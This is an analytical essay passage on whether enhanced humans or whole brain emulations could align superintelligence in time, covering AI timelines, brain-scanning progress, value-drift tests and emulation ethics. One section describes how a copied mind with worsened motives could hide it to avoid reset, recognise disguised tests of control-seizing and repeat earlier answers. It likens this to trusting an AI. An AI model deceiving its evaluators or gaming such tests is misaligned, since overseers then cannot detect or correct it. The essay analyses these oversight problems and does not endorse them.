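Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would end the AI race by halting development. They say that enhanced researchers could not solve alignment in six years while companies continued to compete. The halt would therefore have to last until the researchers had finished, which could take a long time because genetic methods of enhancement are slow.

The critics who compare people with AI estimate that large-scale genetic enhancement is 15 to 30 years away. The first enhanced children would then need about 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve anything, so the process would take at least 40 to 50 years. A more hopeful estimate, in the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that the technology could be ready in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. Even then, the first enhanced children would not be adults until the 2050s.

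AI is moving much faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress is already about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

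They too want a pause, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system. But even a carefully managed slowdown might be too short for genetic enhancement. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration. After a cautious decade of work on alignment, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when a child conceived today would be about 13.

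The next table shows, for different lengths of halt, the chance that the halt is still in force when the enhanced researchers finish. It assumes that the halt has the same chance of collapsing every year.

| Years needed | 2% yearly chance of collapse | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with a fast method for adults | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 25, with the hopeful genetic estimate | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| 45, with the critics' estimate | 40% | 10% | 1% |

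The 25-year row leaves almost no time for the research, so it underestimates how long the genetic route would take. The 10-year row assumes a method that doesn't exist. Brain implants or drugs might in principle enhance adults sooner, but nobody has shown how to greatly increase an adult's intelligence, and each attempt could take months or years to test.

Waiting for moral enhancement would make the timing worse. If a regulator required a 20-year trial of whether a treatment lastingly improved people's motives, and the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the trial alone would cut the plan's chance of success by almost two-thirds. Choosing altruistic adults instead, and interviewing their colleagues, might take a few months.

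Genetic enhancement could still be worth developing in case AI progress stalls or is halted for a long time. As of December 2026, however, AI systems and unenhanced people are far more likely to do most of the work on alignment. The motives of the people who now run AI companies and government agencies are therefore a more urgent concern than those of enhanced researchers who have not yet been born.

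### Which version of the condition fits

A small team building superintelligence needs a modified entry requirement. The project could require members to pass a check of their motives before enhancement and again at every stage, and to accept supervision afterwards, instead of requiring moral enhancement. Members could reasonably consent to this, since nobody has a right to design a superintelligence. The checks would do the most good if the institution also divided power among its members and let outsiders inspect their work.

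The research-first reading would mean spending years of a fragile halt looking for a treatment that may never work. Universal enhancement would be irrelevant, because the team's motives matter regardless of everyone else's.

Parallel development suits a whole population best. An entry requirement wouldn't cover the many people who could build dangerous AI without enhancement, and universal enhancement would need a treatment that doesn't exist. Governments could allow enhancement while funding research on character and better support for very intelligent children. They would also need to restrict dangerous AI research directly for everyone, regardless of character or intelligence.

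## Emulated brains whose motives can be edited

Biology causes many of the difficulties with changing people's motives. Drugs spread through the whole brain, a proper trial takes years, and doctors may be unable to undo a bad result. A person whose brain ran as software might avoid these difficulties, because engineers could alter her abilities or motives, see what happened and undo the changes.

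### How to copy a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how this might work. Technicians would chemically preserve a brain's fine structure, cut the brain into extremely thin slices and scan each slice with a powerful microscope. Software would then trace every neuron through the slices, find the synapses where neurons connect, and estimate how each cell and synapse behaves. Finally, a computer would simulate all the neurons and synapses together, linked to a simulated body and surroundings. Slicing destroys the brain, so the original person would not survive.

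The team could copy a brain without knowing how it produces kindness, much as someone can copy out a book in a language she can't read. If every part of the model followed the right local rules, the whole should behave like the original. This works only if details below some scale don't affect behaviour. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would have to include the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them.

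The table shows how far each step had come by late 2026. It draws mostly on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Furthest progress |
|---|---|
| Preserve | Good enough to show synapses in whole fly and young zebrafish brains, and in small pieces of mouse and human brain |
| Scan | Whole brains of flies and young zebrafish; about one cubic millimetre of mouse or human brain |
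| Reconstruct | Complete for a tiny worm and for adult flies of both sexes; only 104 neurons fully checked in the human sample |
| Simulate | Virtual flies that walk, groom and feed but barely learn; no copy of a particular individual |

The largest complete map, published in September 2026, covers a male fly's central nervous system. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

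Emulating even a mouse brain is a long way off. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that scanning a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the traced neurons by hand another $7–21 billion. Better AI has since made checking far cheaper, and Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that it would cost about as much as scanning. But *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) describes the most detailed map of the mouse's motor cortex, which divides it into 16 subregions and does not trace every synapse.

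The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Advanced AI could shorten that, but the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with AI as able as people at every task, the first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year. Researchers would still have to grow and test neurons, practise on mice and process about 1.2 million blocks of tissue. If AI forecasters are right about the next two years, emulated people will arrive too late to help build the first superintelligence, unless governments halt AI development.

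### A wiring diagram and a copy of a person

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Hobbyists connected the male fly map to video games after it came out. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

A wiring diagram records how many synapses connect one neuron to another, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires. The simplest fly model therefore gives every neuron the same properties and multiplies every synapse count by one constant. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that its engineers also chose by hand how signals from the brain would steer the body, and that separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the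 legs.

Later work has made the link to the body more realistic. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a model, presented in November, that connects each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When the virtual fly turned, the neurons that adjust its steps were active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. This is evidence that the model gets part of the mechanism right, though only for walking.

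Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A simulation of a kind person might likewise say kind things in familiar situations but act quite differently in a new one.

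Current brain models leave out some of what motives depend on most. Few include neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that involves serotonin and dopamine. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that the structures beneath the cortex, which are especially important for values, contain more varied cell types and would be harder to model accurately.

Nobody knows the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that SSRIs and small genetic differences can noticeably alter mood or thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might have the right memories but an altered personality, like someone who has taken a drug for years. In the worst case, the memo suggests, it could be "effectively drunk or insane".

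### Trying out a change of motives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses what he calls augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. Nobody would have to write down human values for a machine, but the mind's motives could change for the worse as its abilities grow.

Bostrom also suggests adjusting an emulation's motives with digital equivalents of drugs. He expects these to be easier to develop than real drugs, since researchers could experiment more freely and reach any part of the brain directly.

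Copies would make for better experiments. To test citalopram, Crockett's team had to compare people who took it with other people who took a placebo, and differences between the two groups could hide or mimic an effect. An emulation team could start two copies of one person from the same saved state, give them the same experiences and change only one of them. Any lasting difference beyond random noise would come from the change. If the change made that copy callous, the team could restore the saved state.

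They could also repeat a test often enough to detect rare behaviour. If a modified copy would betray her colleagues in one out of 1,000 tempting situations, the team would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a betrayal. The memo estimates that an early emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run, so 3,000 one-hour trials would cost $120 million. Though expensive for a test of one person's character, this is a small sum compared with what AI companies spend.

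Better experiments alone would not produce better drugs. Editing a brain's motives requires a detailed understanding of how it works, even though copying the brain requires little. Citalopram seemed to make people care more about pain, whether their own or someone else's, and a perfect digital imitation of the drug would do the same. To increase only concern for others, researchers would have to find the circuits responsible and hope that those circuits did nothing else important. They would also still disagree about whether someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge has improved.

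If a team starts with someone trustworthy, the safer use of this technology is therefore to check that a cognitive enhancement has not changed her motives.

### Whether the copy still has the original's values

Imagine a researcher, Lena, whose colleagues have trusted her for thirty years. She is dying and agrees to have her brain scanned. The team runs the emulation at five times normal speed, which is about the fastest early hardware could manage, according to the memo. They also enlarge her memory so that she can recall everything she reads. After a year, she has experienced five years. She now wants the project to stop sharing its work with governments, though she used to think this sharing was essential.

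Her colleagues have to decide whether this is value drift, a change, made without good reasons, in what a mind cares about. Perhaps Lena has instead read enough to realise that one government is misusing the research, in which case her values haven't changed and she is better informed.

If the team planned ahead, it can investigate. It needs a saved copy of Lena from her first day and a second copy that had the same five years of experience without the larger memory.

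| What the team finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both experienced copies have changed their minds in the same way | Five years of strange experiences, or an error in the emulation |
| Only the copy with the larger memory has changed, and the saved copy accepts her reasons | Better information or reasoning |
| Only the copy with the larger memory has changed, and the saved copy finds her reasons unconvincing | Value drift caused by the larger memory, or reasons too difficult for the saved copy to follow |

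None of these explanations is certain. A mind with a perfect memory might be able to convince the saved copy of something false, so other people should check the reasons too.

The team also has no living Lena to compare the copies with, and an error in the original scan would affect all of them. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a test in which people who knew the scanned person try to tell whether they are talking to that person or to the emulation. They also propose training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers the training. Both tests would be better at detecting lost memories than a slight loss of sympathy for strangers.

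Small changes can also add up. If each enhancement has a 2% chance of causing a serious change that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such change over 20 enhancements is 33%. The team should therefore compare each new version with the first one as well as with the previous one, because otherwise it might approve every step and still end up with a mind very unlike the original.

### Why a copy could pass the tests anyway

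If Lena's motives had got worse, she would have a reason to hide it, since her colleagues would restore an earlier version of her if they found out. She may have helped design the tests, and her enlarged memory would let her repeat the answers she gave before the change.

Resetting Lena after each test would stop her from learning how the tests work. The team could also disguise the tests as ordinary work. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 apparent opportunities to seize control are tests. If Lena can't tell which are real, any opportunity she takes is 99% likely to be a test. But if she can recognise 99% of the tests, only about one unrecognised test remains for every real opportunity, so an opportunity she takes is about 50% likely to be real. Someone who knows the project well may be hardest to fool about the most important decisions, such as setting a superintelligence's aims.

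Because an emulation is software, the team has a complete record of what every simulated neuron did, which no employer of ordinary people has. Working out from that record what the emulation is planning is harder. According to the memo, an enhanced emulation would probably be no easier to trust than an AI, partly because changes to an emulated brain would likely be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose designers chose its structure.

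This is a serious objection, but an accurate copy would start with human motives, which is the advantage over AI that Yudkowsky and Soares see in enhanced people. The advantage shrinks with every enhancement, so it is greatest for a copy the team has barely changed.

### Brain-like AI without human motives

Emulation research could also produce a dangerous AI before it produces a copy of anyone. Engineers might learn how the cortex solves problems and build that into an AI, but leave out the deeper structures that help to make people care about one another. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* warns that this partial success could be a major advance in AI. The resulting system could keep growing, because no skull would limit its size. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts inherited human motives among the possible advantages of emulation as a safer route to superintelligence,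 but he also thinks that promoting it might lead to brain-inspired AI first.

This objection has probably become weaker since 2014. The danger was more credible when AI seemed to need new ideas from neuroscience, but AI companies have since made rapid progress largely without them. The memo estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would bring AI forward by only about a day, though that figure is a rough guess.

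### Fast copies and power

The economist Robin Hanson has written about societies of emulated people since 1994, most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects employers to make vast numbers of copies of a few unusually productive people, many of them running about a thousand times faster than humans. Competition between copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. Ordinary people would struggle to keep up with a society that lived through centuries in a few months.

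By the memo's estimates, the first emulations would run at up to five times normal speed, and all the world's AI chips in 2026 could run only about 2,000 of them. If these estimates are right, the first emulations would be much less overwhelming than those Hanson describes, which come later, when hardware is far cheaper. Governments might therefore have some time to make rules, though how much depends on how quickly AI improves the hardware.

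In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman suggests that copies who share the same values might be willing to let someone delete them for the good of the group. Such a group, which he calls a superorganism, could coordinate better than any human organisation. He thinks this could help solve global problems, but also make it easier for a group to override everyone else's values. An owner who could edit the copies' motives would not have to wait for this loyalty to develop.

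Copying changes the risk even in a small, well-chosen team. In the earlier example, a team of 50 different people who had passed a check of their motives had a 4% chance of including three potential abusers, enough to subvert the project. If the team instead consisted of 50 copies of one person who had passed, the chance that she was a potential abuser would be only 1.5%. But if she was, all 50 copies would be too, and requiring several members to agree would protect no one. A mixed team, with people outside it who can stop the work, is safer.

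### Whether trial copies are people

Hurting an emulated person is not yet a concern, and Mineault says today's virtual fly brains are not conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap leaves open whether a successful human emulation would be conscious. In a 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation, Sandberg recommends that researchers assume, as a precaution, that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse, for example, would get the same protection from pain as a real one.

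A trial on a human copy shows how a change would affect Lena's motives only if the copy's mind works as Lena's did. But the more closely it does, the stronger the reason to think that the copy is a person whom the team could wrong. The 3,000 trials of a modified Lena would each put a separate copy through an hour of temptation or fear, then end or reset it. Some edits might also cause unforeseen despair or paranoia.

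Lena could agree to all this before her scan, and every copy would remember agreeing. That is better than no consent, but a volunteer in an ordinary drug trial can also change her mind and leave. If the copies had the same right, one whose motives had got worse could use it to avoid being caught. The team could pause a copy who withdrew, store her safely and ask independent people to decide when to run her again. She would lose time but not her life, though she would still depend on whoever kept the file.

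Sparrow's objection to living under someone else's power applies more strongly to emulations than to people who take a pill. Whoever controls the computer can pause Lena, copy her or change what she wants without her noticing. Even a kind owner would still have this power over her, like Pettit's kind master. To give her any real independence, the law would have to forbid secret edits and prevent any single company or official from making open ones alone. It would also have to give her someone outside the project to complain to.
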